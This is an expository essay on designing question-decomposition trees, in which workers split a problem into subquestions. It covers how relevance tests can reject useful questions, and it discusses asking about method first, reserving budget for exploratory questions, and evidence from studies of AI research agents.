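Success shows that the result would have helped, but not why no worker found it. The designer next inserts only the question, "Why does the city keep repairing this street?", and lets a worker answer it. If the tree now succeeds, its workers could have found the result if they had asked the question. The relevance test is to blame only if someone thought of the question and rejected it. The designer can't tell a rejected question from one that nobody thought of unless workspaces record rejected subquestions and the reasons for rejecting them.

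The branch where the designer inserts the result also matters. If the tree succeeds when she inserts the street repairs into the branch on tunnel costs, but fails when she inserts them into the branch on the city's debts, then someone has to get the fact to the right worker as well as find it. Getting it there is a job for an archive.

Inserting one result at a time can miss facts that are useful only together. Suppose a tree fails to determine whether there will be a step at the platform, and its workers don't know that the height of the train floors and the height of the platforms are related. Inserting either height alone may change nothing, and the designer could wrongly conclude that neither was missing. She should run the tree with neither height, with each one alone, and with both. *What Breaks in Multi-Image Schema Application?* (2026) uses this kind of design with AI models that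 answer questions about sets of 16 images. It supplies two kinds of intermediate information independently and keeps the images, the question and the correct answer the same. If both heights together still don't help, the workers may lack the rule that connects them, and the designer can insert that next.

### The experiment that would test the objection

Diagnosing individual failures can show that a relevance test sometimes rejects a useful question, but not whether trees would do better overall without the test, because the test also keeps out questions that waste budget. Finding that out requires a controlled comparison of trees with and without the test, on the same problems and with the same workers and budget.

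Suppose trees with the test solve 10% of the problems, which happens to be Relay's success rate, and the designer wants to detect a rise to 20% without it. She accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the number of problems needed in each arm of the comparison is approximately

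n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The calculation gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 problems per arm. Smaller improvements need far more:

| Solved with the test on | Solved with the test off | Problems needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | About 60 |
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 10% | 15% | About 680 |
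| 10% | 12% | About 3,800 |

With only 40 problems per arm, as many as Relay attempted in total, the experiment would have roughly a one in four chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%. Running 200 problems in both arms at Mosaic's pace would take at least 400 to 800 hours, so the experiment is more practical with models than with people.

Using the same problems in both arms can reduce the number of problems needed, since some are hard for any tree. The designer compares the two results for each problem and looks only at the problems where they differ. If 12% of problems are solved only with the test off and 2% only with it on, about 110 problems are enough. If success in one arm doesn't predict success in the other, she still needs about 200, so 200 is a sensible number to plan for. Repeating each problem several times, as Cai and colleagues did, makes the results steadier, but running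 50 problems four times is not equivalent to running 200 different problems.

The choice of problems matters more than these refinements. If only one problem in five needs a result that the test rejects, and turning the test off doubles success on those problems from 10% to 20%, the overall rate rises from 10% to 12%. The designer would need about 3,800 problems per arm to detect the increase. She should include plenty of problems that seem to need such results, have someone label them before any tree runs, and analyse them separately. The problems should also have answers that a program or an uninvolved judge can check, and their solutions shouldn't be in the models' training data.

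Both arms should give workers the same view of the root question, and the budget should cover every subquestion, including those that turn out not to help. Otherwise the trees without the test might do better because they had more money or context.

The designer also needs to check that turning the relevance test off changes what workers ask. If workers without the test still ask whatever looks best for the next step, as most people did in Meder and colleagues' guessing game, workers in both arms will ask nearly the same questions and solve nearly the same problems, and the designer will learn nothing about exploratory subquestions. She can check by applying the test afterwards to every subquestion from the arm without it and counting how many would have failed.

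## First remedy: asking what approach to take

When a tree has failed because nobody asked the right question, the designer may be able to fix it without loosening the relevance test, by having workers ask how to approach a problem before they start on it. A subquestion about method has an obvious purpose, and its answer can lead other workers to do things they couldn't have justified on their own.

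### Two questions in place of one

Ought described the pattern in its 2018 talk and called it in some ways the most important of its examples. It works like this:

1. A worker with a hard problem asks, "What approach should we take to this problem?"
2. A second worker receives that question, splits it up if necessary, and returns an approach.
3. The first worker asks for the result of carrying out that approach on the problem.
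4. A third worker carries it out, delegating parts of it, and returns the result.

In step 2, the second worker might ask which similar problems people have solved, what worked on them, and which of two candidate methods suits this case better. These subquestions only have to help her choose a method. She can also add another layer by asking how to choose an approach. Ought expected the approach to change radically as the budget for the method question grew. With 15 minutes, a worker will probably suggest the usual way of dividing up the problem, while workers in a large subtree could compare dozens of alternatives.

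However, the question about method doesn't pass every relevance test. It fails the narrowing test because learning that an approach is promising doesn't rule out any answer to the original problem. It also fails the one-step value test because a worker who hears the approach and then has to answer immediately can't answer any better than before. Asking for a method and asking someone to carry it out are useful only together, like the two heights in the platform example. The question does pass the stated-route test, because the worker can write, "If the answer were X, I would have someone do X." A designer who prefers either of the stricter tests has to value the two questions as a pair or exempt questions about method.

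### Five shorter streets

Suppose the root question is this puzzle. The houses on a street are numbered 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Which house is it, and how many houses are on the street?

No worker sees how to begin, so the first one asks about the approach. The answer is, "Solve five simpler problems of this kind and report what they share." The worker who carries this out gives five others a short street each and asks for the sum of all its house numbers as well as the house, if there is one:

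| Houses on the street | Sum of all house numbers | House with equal sums on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | None |
| 6 | 21 | None |
| 7 | 28 | None |
| 8 | 36 | House 6 |
| 9 | 45 | None |

She notices that 36 is 6 × 6 and that none of the other sums is a square. Another worker checks whether this is a coincidence. The numbers to the left of house *x* add up to *x*(*x* − 1)/2, and those up to and including house *x* add up to *x*(*x* + 1)/2. The two sides are equal exactly when all the numbers on the street add up to the sum of these two expressions, which is *x*². A last worker uses a spreadsheet to test the 451 possible lengths and finds one that works: 288 houses, with the two sides equal at house 204.

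This took nine workspaces below the root, or two and a quarter hours at 15 minutes each. Without the method question, nobody would have had a good reason to study a street of eight houses, because it is too short to be the answer and no fact about it rules out any street that is long enough. Once the task was to "solve five simpler problems", each short street was clearly relevant.

The example is easy because a worker can spot the pattern in small cases, confirm it with a few lines of algebra, and explain it to the next worker in one sentence.

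### Easier problems and advice for models

Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) tested a machine version of the same approach, *LADDER*, on integrals, a standard type of calculus problem. A model writes easier variants of a hard integral, then easier variants of those, and trains on them while a program checks its answers numerically. A small model that had solved 1% of 100 test integrals solved 82% after training on variants of ten others. Training on those ten hard integrals alone never got it above 3%.

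They also gave a larger model extra training for individual problems in the 20-question qualifying exam for a university integration contest. General training on variants had raised its score from 50% to 73%. For each problem it still couldn't solve, the model wrote about 800 variants and trained on them, which raised the score to 90%. That is only three or four more problems, and a problem counted as solved if the model got it right at any point during the extra training. But the extra training worked better than letting the model make 100 attempts. It didn't help a model that had skipped the general training.

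Choosing the easier problems was difficult. When the researchers just asked for easier versions, the model repeated itself, so they had to suggest specific changes and vary the instructions, for example by telling it to think like Euler. They limited how many times it could simplify a variant because the later ones lost their connection to the original. Many variants were harder than the problems they came from, including the first "simpler" integral in the paper's own example. The original integral in that example cancels down to the second variant.

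*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) describes a way around this. A model writes two or three easier problems that teach the skills a hard problem requires, and a test then shows whether studying them helps with the hard one. But the model has a verified solution to the hard problem when it writes them, and a worker in a tree doesn't.

Simonds and Yoshiyama's model stored the lesson in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, whereas workers in a tree have to write it down. Writing does preserve some of the lesson. In *Executable Functional Abstractions* (2025), showing a small model one correctly solved variant of a problem raised its pass rate on other variants by 16.65% on average. Those variants were very similar, so this is closer to passing on a worked example than a general skill.

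*RLAD* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest experiment to Ought's two questions. One model reads a maths problem and writes a short note on how to approach it, such as a useful technique or a mistake to avoid. A second model solves the problem using the note. The first model earns a reward when the second succeeds, and a separate check rejects notes that reveal the answer.

With 256 attempts per problem on a mathematics competition, at least one attempt was right 65% of the time without notes. This rose to 71% when 16 different notes each guided 16 attempts. With 65,536 attempts, the figures were 82% without notes and 87% with them. Shifting effort from more attempts to more notes helped more as the total budget grew.

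Advice didn't always help, though. Before this training, the solver's accuracy on an easier competition fell from 86% to 78% when it received notes. A designer who adds a method question therefore has to check that workers can use the answers. Qu and colleagues rewarded notes for helping with problems whose answers were known, so their results support asking about method first but don't show that this uncovers results whose use nobody could foresee.

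### Replacing insight with search

Critics of amplification have asked about discoveries for which no worker could suggest an approach. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined agents that know only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stop running at the end of that day. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that relies on second derivatives. He chose this example because no everyday metaphor explains the method well enough for someone to use it in a design.

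Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually. A commenter on the post accepted that 100,000 scientists working a week each could probably replace one working for a year, but doubted that ten million working ten minutes each could replace one working for a week. The ten million would have almost 10,000 times as many working minutes in total, but the commenter worried that nobody can absorb enough in ten minutes to build on it, unless the scientists blindly execute steps of a calculation that none of them understands.

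Christiano replied that a tree can replace a stroke of insight with a search. Some workers generate many proposals, drawing on what people tend to suggest, and others evaluate them. Nobody needs to explain in advance why a proposal might work. "Does this proposal solve the problem?" is relevant by any of the three tests if a "yes" would settle the matter and is likely enough to make the question worth asking. The search also relies on evaluators who can't be fooled by a bad proposal, and ensuring this is a serious problem in itself.

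The commenter Vaniver doubted that the search would cover the possible proposals. Isolated workers need some way to avoid all examining the same ones, and if a proposal includes continuous quantities, there may be no valid way to list the possibilities. Christiano answered that workers can pick proposals at random.

Random picking removes the need for a shared list but takes more evaluations. If exactly one of 10,000 proposals works, workers going down a list have a 95% chance of finding it within 9,500 evaluations. If they pick at random and don't know what others have tried, they need about 30,000 for the same chance. With continuous quantities, the number of picks needed depends on what fraction of the range works. If one proposal in a million is good enough, a 95% chance of finding one takes about three million picks.

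A search through finished proposals also gives no credit for partial progress. If a solution consists of three steps, each with 10,000 possibilities, and evaluators can recognise only the complete solution, there are a trillion combinations to try. The search becomes manageable if someone can recognise a correct first step, but the original objection was that nobody can recognise one.

Vaniver also doubted that a system relying on brute force could compete with faster ones, and he questioned whether isolated branches could learn from each other. Christiano replied that the hypothetical tree was never meant to be competitive, since a distilled model would replace it. Whether distillation works is a separate question from whether the search would succeed with unlimited resources.

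### Checking Ramanujan's results and finding them

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan solved the street puzzle as soon as he heard it. He gave a continued fraction, an expression built from fractions within fractions, that covered every street with this property, not just the one with between 50 and 500 houses. When asked how he did it, he said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and that when he asked himself which one, it came to him.

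Zhu (2019), in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, uses the story to question whether a tree could know everything that a theorem-proving program with Ramanujan's style of thinking knows. Zhu has no doubt that explicit steps can verify Ramanujan's results, since mathematicians have verified nearly all of the roughly 3,900 that Ramanujan compiled. He doubts that such steps could reproduce the intuitions that led to the results.

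The puzzle shows how different the two tasks are. The continued fraction for the square root of two works, and it produces the approximations 3/2, 7/5 and 17/12. Multiplying each numerator by its denominator gives 6, 35 and 204, which are the correct house numbers on streets of 8, 49 and 288 houses. A worker can check those three cases in minutes, and another can look for a general proof. But the five short streets led only to a condition that workers could test on each length in turn, and nothing in them suggested the square root of two.

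Ramanujan's own account resembles Ought's pattern of one question about the form of the answer and another about the details. A worker who can't sense that the answer is a continued fraction might still find it by listing 20 common mathematical forms and having others try each. This search replaces Ramanujan's first step and takes a reasonable amount of work, because the list is short and any mathematician could write it. It doesn't help with results that took a new form, as many of Ramanujan's did.

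One comment on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* argues that Ramanujan's thinking wasn't wholly different from that of other brilliant mathematicians, so a system that can imitate today's best could imitate him too. Another suggests that a tree would first have to work out how such a theorem-prover operates, and that the budget it needs could grow much faster than the program's own. In either case, if the tree only needs his results, it can check guesses supplied by something else. If it has to make the guesses itself, it needs either his intuition or a search wide enough to do without it.

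### When nobody can suggest the right approach

The workers who answer the question about method are no more imaginative than the other workers. If they apply the same relevance test, they will reject approaches for the same reasons that others reject subquestions. A cryptographer in 1800 who asked how to find a better cipher would have heard about better code tables, not prime numbers. Asking how to choose an approach has the same limitation.

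The answer "Try every topic in the library and see whether it helps" avoids this because it needs no foresight. Every topic is then relevant to carrying out the approach, so workers don't have to defend each one individually. But the relevance test now excludes almost nothing, and only the budget still limits what workers do. As with the question about Andrew's marriage, a worker can make any curiosity relevant by placing a suitable question above it.

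The budget severely limits how many topics a tree can try. If the library has 10,000 topics and each takes ten minutes to try, trying them all takes 100,000 minutes. A tree with a budget of 1,000 minutes can try 100 topics, so if exactly one is useful and the workers pick at random, they have a 1% chance of finding it. If the problem needs two topics together, there are almost 50 million pairs, and trying them all at ten minutes each would take about 950 years.

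Even at one minute per topic, the search takes ten times the available time, and a worker is more likely to miss a connection that isn't obvious. Grouping the topics is much better when it works. With 100 fields of 100 topics each, workers can spend 1,000 minutes trying every field, then another 1,000 trying every topic in the best one, which is a fiftieth of the original time. However, workers have to recognize the useful field as promising before anyone has found the useful topic in it. A cryptographer in 1800 would not have seen number theory that way.

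A good shortlist is usually what makes a search affordable. If experienced workers can list 100 topics with a 30% chance of including the right one, the tree's chance of success rises from 1% to 30% on the same budget. Broadly trained language models may be particularly good at making such lists. But a model will list a topic only if it assigns at least a small chance that the topic matters, so the shortlist helps least with the questions central to the objection.

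### What distillation can save

Christiano's answer about the work required depends on a trained model learning to skip most of the search. There is some evidence that models can learn from their own attempts at a hard problem. *Aristotle* (2025) reports that retraining a theorem-proving system on records of unsuccessful searches let it solve problems the original model couldn't with the same amount of search. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) keeps training a model while it works on a single problem, and reports new best results on almost every problem attempted.

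However, training needs successful attempts to learn from. Simonds and Yoshiyama's small model didn't improve when it trained only on integrals it couldn't solve. A tree with a 1% chance of finding the useful topic faces the same difficulty. If designers run it on 10,000 similar problems, about 100 runs should succeed, and a model may learn from them which topics tend to help. This would take ten million minutes of labour, or 19 years around the clock, although models would do it much faster. If the problem is unlike any other, there may be no successful run to learn from.

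A model may also learn things on small searches that don't help with larger ones. Suppose it solves problems with 20 yes-or-no choices quickly because it has learned a rule for guessing the first choice. A worker with a 21-choice problem splits it in two, one half starting with "yes" and the other with "no". The first choice is now fixed in both halves, so the rule saves no time. The worker can't ask the model to state the rule, because the model only follows it implicitly. She can ask how likely each half is to contain a solution and start with the more likely one. That helps if the model has learned to estimate these probabilities, but it wouldn't recover every kind of shortcut.

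### Which rejected questions it rescues

For an idealised tree with unlimited resources, asking about method is a nearly complete reply to the objection. The tree can try every proposal anyone could write down, so it will find any solution that its workers can recognise. It can't deduce the state of a particular street from an armchair, but with access to the city's accounts it would eventually read every line. For a tree that someone has to pay for, the answer depends on why the relevance test rejected the question:

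| Rejected question | Idealised tree | Tree that someone runs |
|---|---|---|
| A fact useful only with another fact | Works | Works if a worker can find out how the facts combine |
| An exercise that teaches a skill | Works, because a search can replace the skill | Works partly, as far as workers can write the lesson down or a model can learn it |
| A result with no foreseeable use | Works if workers can recognise the solution | Usually fails, unless the topic makes the shortlist |

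This remedy works most clearly for the two heights at the platform. A worker who asks how to find out whether there will be a step may get the reply, "Compare the train floors with the platforms." She can then ask about both heights together, and this takes one extra workspace.

In the example of the repeatedly repaired street, it matters which worker asks what approach to take. The worker studying the city's debts could ask how to estimate interest rates, but a good answer wouldn't lead her to the street. A worker near the root who asks how to compare two transit designs may well be told that someone should check for signs of unstable ground along each route, and the repair records are an obvious place to look.

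Asking what approach to take makes most sense near the root of the tree, where the answer can redirect a whole branch and the time is spent only once. In a tree with a budget of 1,000 minutes, six 15-minute workspaces for the question would use 9%. If every worker asked it, much of the budget would go to discussing small tasks that people already know how to do.

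## Second remedy: a reserved budget for exploratory subquestions

Asking what approach to take doesn't help when nobody shortlists the right topic. A designer can instead reserve part of the tree's budget for exploratory subquestions, which workers may ask without explaining how the answers would be useful. The recorded permission to ask them, including its limits on budget and conduct, is called a licence.

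A licence is a design proposal that no known experiment has tested in a question tree. The evidence for its details comes by analogy from AI agents working on research problems, and the budget calculations use assumed numbers.

### What goes into a licence

For the transit tree, a licence might contain these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who may use it | Any worker in the tree |
| Limit | 100 of the tree's 1,000 minutes, and at most ten minutes per question |
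| Topics | Anything unexplained that a worker notices in the city's records |
| End | When the minutes run out, or when the tree has used 600 minutes in total |
| Unused minutes | Return to the root |

The licence waives the relevance test only for the exploratory subquestion itself. Someone who receives the question "Why does the city keep repairing this street?" can ask for the repair records only if she shows that they help explain the repairs. Otherwise one licensed question could grow into a whole branch of subquestions that nobody has to justify.

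Ought's Mosaic application already had most of the features a reserved budget requires, because a worker could pass part of her time budget along with a subquestion. She could pass along minutes reserved for exploration in the same way if the software kept them separate from ordinary minutes. If workers could mix the two, they would probably spend the reserved minutes on ordinary work whenever they ran short.

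Workers should return licensed minutes they can't use, because someone who must spend ten minutes on something will ask a pointless question if she has no better one.

### Who may explore

Giving the licence to the worker at the root has advantages, since she knows what the whole tree is for and an overseer has only one person to watch. It also has drawbacks. She never sees the city's accounts, so she can't notice that the city has repaired the same street three times. She also chose the first split of the problem, and may look for missing topics in the places she has already thought of.

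*SwarmResearch* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in a system for improving computer programs. A coordinating agent has a fixed number of search agents to assign. Some are explorers, which start with a clean context and see only the version of the program that the coordinator chooses for them. Virk and her co-authors had to tell the coordinator not to prescribe specific ideas, because it could get stuck on one family of ideas and pass that limitation on to the other agents.

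The system matched or beat two rivals on 13 of 15 tasks, though with only one run per task. In a smaller comparison, the coordinator, restricted to choosing starting points, beat the best fixed arrangement of agents on four of five tasks, averaged over three runs. This supports letting the root worker control the exploratory budget without choosing the topics.

If any worker may explore, the people who notice odd details can investigate them. The remaining 900 minutes cover 60 ordinary workspaces of 15 minutes each, so dividing the reserve equally would give each worker less than two minutes to explore, which is too little to be useful. It works better to keep the reserve in a common pool and let workers apply for ten minutes at a time.

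Someone then has to choose among the applications. Ought suggested that the question-answering system could eventually allocate work itself, by answering questions such as which workspace a person should see next. Here that would bring back the relevance test, because a worker asked to pick the best application will naturally favour the one whose use she can see. Choosing applications by lot avoids this bias.

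The remaining option is a small, separate tree whose workers know the root question but see none of the directed work. An overseer can easily track how much of the budget it uses, and can shut it down without disturbing anything else. Its workers also aren't attached to an approach that others have spent hours refining.

*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a fresh start helps coding agents. At set times, the method makes four copies of an agent, keeping its files but wiping its conversation history. It lets all four continue for a while, then keeps the one with the highest score. On 11 tasks, with scores rescaled from 0 to 1, an uninterrupted agent averaged 0.45. Wiping the history alone raised this to 0.55, making copies alone raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71.

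The choice depends on what the designer thinks is missing. Workers spread throughout the tree are more likely to notice a strange local fact, while workers in a separate tree are more likely to try an approach that the others have stopped considering.

### How much to set aside

Suppose a tree has 1,000 minutes and a 10% chance of answering the root question by directed work alone. The designer reserves 100 minutes for ten exploratory questions of ten minutes each. This leaves 900 minutes for directed work and lowers its chance of success to 9%. Each exploratory question has a 2% chance of producing a stepping stone, and a tree with a stepping stone answers the root question half the time.

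The chance that at least one of the ten questions produces a stepping stone is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. The tree's overall chance of success is therefore

0.183 × 0.50 + 0.817 × 0.09 = 0.165

Reserving a tenth of the budget raises the chance of success from 10% to about 16.5% if workers recognise every stepping stone they find. If they recognise only one in ten, each question's chance of helping falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance that at least one of the ten helps is 2.0%. The overall chance of success is then 0.020 × 0.50 + 0.980 × 0.09, or about 9.8%, slightly lower than without exploration. Whether workers recognise a stepping stone depends largely on how the tree stores it.

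To find the break-even point, write *D* for the chance of success with the whole budget spent on directed work, *d* for the chance after the cut, and *s* for the chance with a stepping stone. Exploration pays if the chance of at least one usable find is greater than

(*D* − *d*) / (*s* − *d*) = (0.10 − 0.09) / (0.50 − 0.09) = 2.4%

Spread over ten questions, that is about 0.25% per question, or one usable find per 400 questions. If 2% of questions produce stepping stones, workers have to recognise at least one in eight of those stepping stones to reach that rate.

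The break-even rate depends heavily on how much taking time from directed work reduces the chance of success. If losing the last 100 minutes cut that chance from 10% to 5%, each question would need about a 1.2% chance of a usable find. If the directed work had stalled, so that 900 minutes achieved as much as 1,000, any chance above zero would be enough. The designer can estimate this loss by running some trees with the smaller budget and no exploration. A licence makes most sense for problems where a bigger directed budget has stopped helping.

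The same assumptions can suggest how large the reserve should be, if the chances of success with and without a stepping stone both fall in proportion to the minutes left for directed work:

| Chance of a usable find per question | 10% reserved | 20% reserved | 30% reserved | 50% reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16.5% | 20.1% | 21.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.5% | 11.0% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 10.0% |
| 0.2% | 9.8% | 9.4% | 8.9% | 7.2% |

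(The entries are the tree's overall chance of success. With nothing reserved it is 10%.)

At a rate of 2%, the best reserve is about a third of the budget, and at 0.2% the designer shouldn't reserve anything. Nobody knows the real rate for any question tree. Reserving a tenth of the budget is a reasonable first trial because it loses only 0.2 percentage points if exploration fails (the bottom row) and captures more than half of the possible gain if exploration goes well.

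Larger reserves have worked elsewhere. Fork-and-flush starts four copies a third of the way through the budget and another four at two thirds. Each copy uses about 6% of the total, so the six losing copies use about 36% of the budget on work that the method discards. Even so, it averaged 0.78 over 13 tasks, against 0.47 for a single agent with the same budget and 0.54 for the best of four shorter independent runs. However, every copy was trying to improve the same score, so comparing scores immediately showed which one had done best, and exploratory subquestions give no such signal.

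### Ways of choosing topics

A random draw isn't biased by anyone's idea of what matters, but in the library with one useful topic among 10,000, each draw has a 0.01% chance of finding it, about 25 times too low to break even. Drawing from the experienced workers' shortlist of 100 topics is barely worthwhile. Ten draws have a 3% chance of finding the useful one, which raises the tree's overall chance of success to 10.2%, compared with 10% for directed work alone.

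A little randomness can also widen the range of ideas a model proposes. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) describes training a small model to propose research ideas, partly through "serendipitous action swaps" that expose it to unfamiliar behaviour early on. Out of seven categories of research, the trained model covered about 1.4 more than the original. Without the swaps, the gain was about half as large. The category count measures variety, not whether the extra ideas led to useful research.

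Choosing subquestions by novelty is difficult because there is no agreed measure of how different questions are. Telling a model to be bolder may also reduce variety. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a set of product ideas that a model had twice revised to make them bolder scored 0.575 for diversity, while the model's new solutions to problems that students had picked scored 0.739. People working without AI produced the most diverse ideas.

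A filter may work better than an instruction. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent ways to train misbehaviour out of language models. In two extra runs, a second model rejected any proposal it didn't rate as surprising enough. On a scale of 1 to 100, the novelty of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 in one run and from 42 to 66 in the other. Both runs matched or beat the unfiltered ones on the benchmarks the agents were working on. In a separate test of behaviour, one of the novel methods did much better than its unfiltered counterpart and the other did worse.

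Surprise in the answers is another possible guide, but a program that seeks out whatever it predicts badly can end up watching random static on a television, because the static never becomes predictable. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, describe how researchers addressed this well-known "noisy TV problem" by rewarding learning progress, the rate at which predictions improve. They argue that current AI agents lack this kind of curiosity and only vary how they sample from what they already know.

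In a question tree, workers could write down a prediction before each answer arrives. Suppose their average Brier score on passenger numbers for individual days stays at 0.25 over four questions, while on street repairs it falls from 0.25 to 0.20, 0.14 and 0.09. The workers are learning about the repairs, so the next question should be about repairs too. But comparing even two topics this way uses eight of the ten questions in the reserve. Learning progress is therefore a better guide for a large reserve than for a small one.

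*AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a system that searches datasets for surprising findings without a research question. The system builds on Bayesian surprise, which measures how far evidence shifts a belief, so a coin toss that changes no belief does not count as surprising. In a study of more than 500 hypotheses, 67% of the findings that the system scored as surprising also surprised experts in the field. This is encouraging for using exploratory subquestions to collect unexpected facts, though a surprising fact may not help answer the root question.

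A model can also judge directly whether a topic is interesting. *OMNI* (2023) proposed this for programs that learn one skill after another, arguing that models trained on human writing have absorbed some of people's sense of what is worth doing. Its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), adds a check that would suit a question tree. The system compares each new task with the most similar ones in its archive, and a model decides whether the new one is interestingly different. This avoids a numerical measure of difference but relies on the model's judgment.

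That taste seems to be fairly conventional. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared proposals by AI agents with papers by human researchers and found far more agreement about which problems to study, and why, than about how to study them. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites evidence that models' ideas cluster in narrow regions and that adding agents may not solve this. A model should therefore be good at excluding trivial topics, such as the colour of the seats, but it may also exclude topics that everyone else has neglected.

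People's sense of what is interesting has led to some successes. Visitors to Picbreeder, a picture-breeding website, evolved a recognisable skull in 74 generations without setting out to make one. When Woolley and Stanley later made that picture the goal of an automatic search, all 20 attempts failed to reproduce it, though each ran for 30,000 generations. But people typically tire after 10 to 20 generations in a session, so a designer can't ask one person to judge thousands of candidate questions.

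A designer can set a minimum standard for topics instead of ranking them, and treat every topic that meets it as equal. Minimal criteria novelty search similarly gives candidates that fail its standard no credit for being different. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive also had a minimum standard, the ability to edit code.

An exploratory subquestion might qualify if a worker can answer it in ten minutes, nobody in the tree has already answered it, and someone else could check the answer. None of these conditions depends on the root question, so a deceptive measure of progress can't affect which subquestions qualify. The standard must stay low, because adding a condition such as "the answer might plausibly matter" would bring back the relevance test.

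A designer who runs several trees can look for questions that would help more than one of them. Suppose the city also wants to know where to build housing and why its water mains keep bursting. "Where is the ground unstable?" would help with both, so a worker has a reason to ask it even if nobody on the transit tree can yet see a use for it. If three trees share the work of answering a question and each is equally likely to benefit, the break-even rate for each tree falls from about 0.25% per question to about 0.08%. The shared answers may also be more useful in general, since a question that helps with three problems is less likely to depend on the details of one. But nobody would collect a result that had no foreseeable use in any of the trees.

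The most sensible method for a first trial is probably to remove any questions proposed by workers that fall below a minimum standard, then draw at random from the rest. This takes few resources and is easy to inspect, and nobody has to decide which question is best. The random draws from the library had poor odds because the library was so large. Workers who propose only what strikes them as odd will produce a much shorter list, although nobody has measured how good that list would be.

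### Research agents with and without assigned directions

The closest evidence on how much freedom to give comes from teams of AI agents doing research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked two teams of nine agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23.

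Each agent in one team received a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. That team scored 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents in the other team chose their own directions and soon converged on a few approaches. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), they scored almost three times as high as the human researchers, which means a little under 0.69.

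The agents did worse with more detailed guidance. When Wen and colleagues had a model write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, progress was much slower. The pool was heavily skewed towards one approach, and many ideas that sounded well founded didn't work. The agents also did worse with a fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing than with no workflow. Wen and colleagues made these observations in development runs and say they haven't validated them at full scale. They also report that agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail, which is a reason not to choose what to explore based on anyone's forecast of success.

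The later study by Chen and colleagues makes this less clear. They collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers and started one run from each idea. Another 30 runs chose their own direction, and the two groups performed about equally well.

Chen and colleagues also tested variety within a team. For one type of misbehaviour, they ran 21 teams of five agents. Seven teams started with no human idea, seven with one idea shared by all five agents, and seven with a different idea for each agent. The teams without a human idea finished slightly ahead, but the difference was too small to mean much. Variety was measured in bits, where 0 means every recent method belongs to one family and 3 means an even spread over eight families. Teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits and teams with a shared idea at 1.5. That difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of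 the runs all three kinds of team were near 0.4.

The two studies may not contradict each other, because Wen and colleagues assigned vague directions while Chen and colleagues assigned specific ideas. The first result may also have been partly luck, since it compared one team with another. And convergence may do no harm when the popular approach works. In the later study, scores kept rising while variety stayed flat or declined slightly, as one would expect if the problems weren't deceptive.

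Chen and colleagues' agents could all see a leaderboard and each other's results. Virk and her co-authors blame this kind of sharing for convergence, because agents that see a stronger solution tend to abandon their own direction and improve the leading one. In a case study on making a language model produce text faster, the most useful technique came from the 23rd agent to finish, which had started again from the original program after others had spent a long time refining different approaches.

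Every agent in these studies was trying to raise a score, and none had permission to pursue something irrelevant, so the studies are only an analogy for giving workers that permission. They suggest assigning each exploratory worker a different broad area, such as "the ground" or "the city's contractors", and letting her choose the question. They also suggest hiding the tree's leading answer from her until she has finished. Both measures take almost no effort, so they are worth trying even though the evidence for them is mixed.

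### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop when the reserved minutes run out, which is how open-ended searches such as the one in *AutoDiscovery* typically end. Stopping at the first stepping stone would save little time. If each question has a 2% chance of finding one, a ten-question search would still run through 9.1 questions on average, and a 30-question search about 23, saving 73 minutes out of 300. Stopping early could also miss a second find that is useful only together with the first.

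A short run of failures is weak evidence for ending exploration. If each question has a 2% chance of producing a stepping stone, ten questions in a row will produce none 82% of the time. A designer would need 149 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, and about 1,200 to be equally confident that it is below the break-even rate of 0.25%. At ten questions per tree, that is 120 trees. One tree's results therefore can't show whether its licence is worth having, so the designer has to pool results from many trees working on similar problems.

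The timing of exploration matters as well as the amount. The 50% chance of success assumed that the tree still had 900 minutes left to use a stepping stone, and one found in the last ten minutes would be almost worthless. But workers who explore at the beginning haven't yet come across anything odd in the accounts. A designer could spend part of the reserve exploring broad areas at the start and keep the rest for workers' applications until the tree has used about 600 minutes.

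The exploratory budget may need a minimum as well as a maximum. Some of the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested explored too little, and one explored too much. A maximum prevents only too much exploration. To prevent too little, the designer can require the tree to use, say, half of its exploratory minutes before it returns any, as long as workers have proposed enough questions that meet the minimum standard.

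An exploratory question should end after its ten minutes unless the worker can now explain how a longer investigation would help. If she learns that the street is sinking and that one design puts a tunnel under it, she can write down a reason to study the ground further. The question then passes the stated-route test and no longer needs the licence. Further work on it can come out of the ordinary budget, which leaves the remaining exploratory minutes for questions that nobody can justify yet.

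## Keeping exploratory results where later workers can find them

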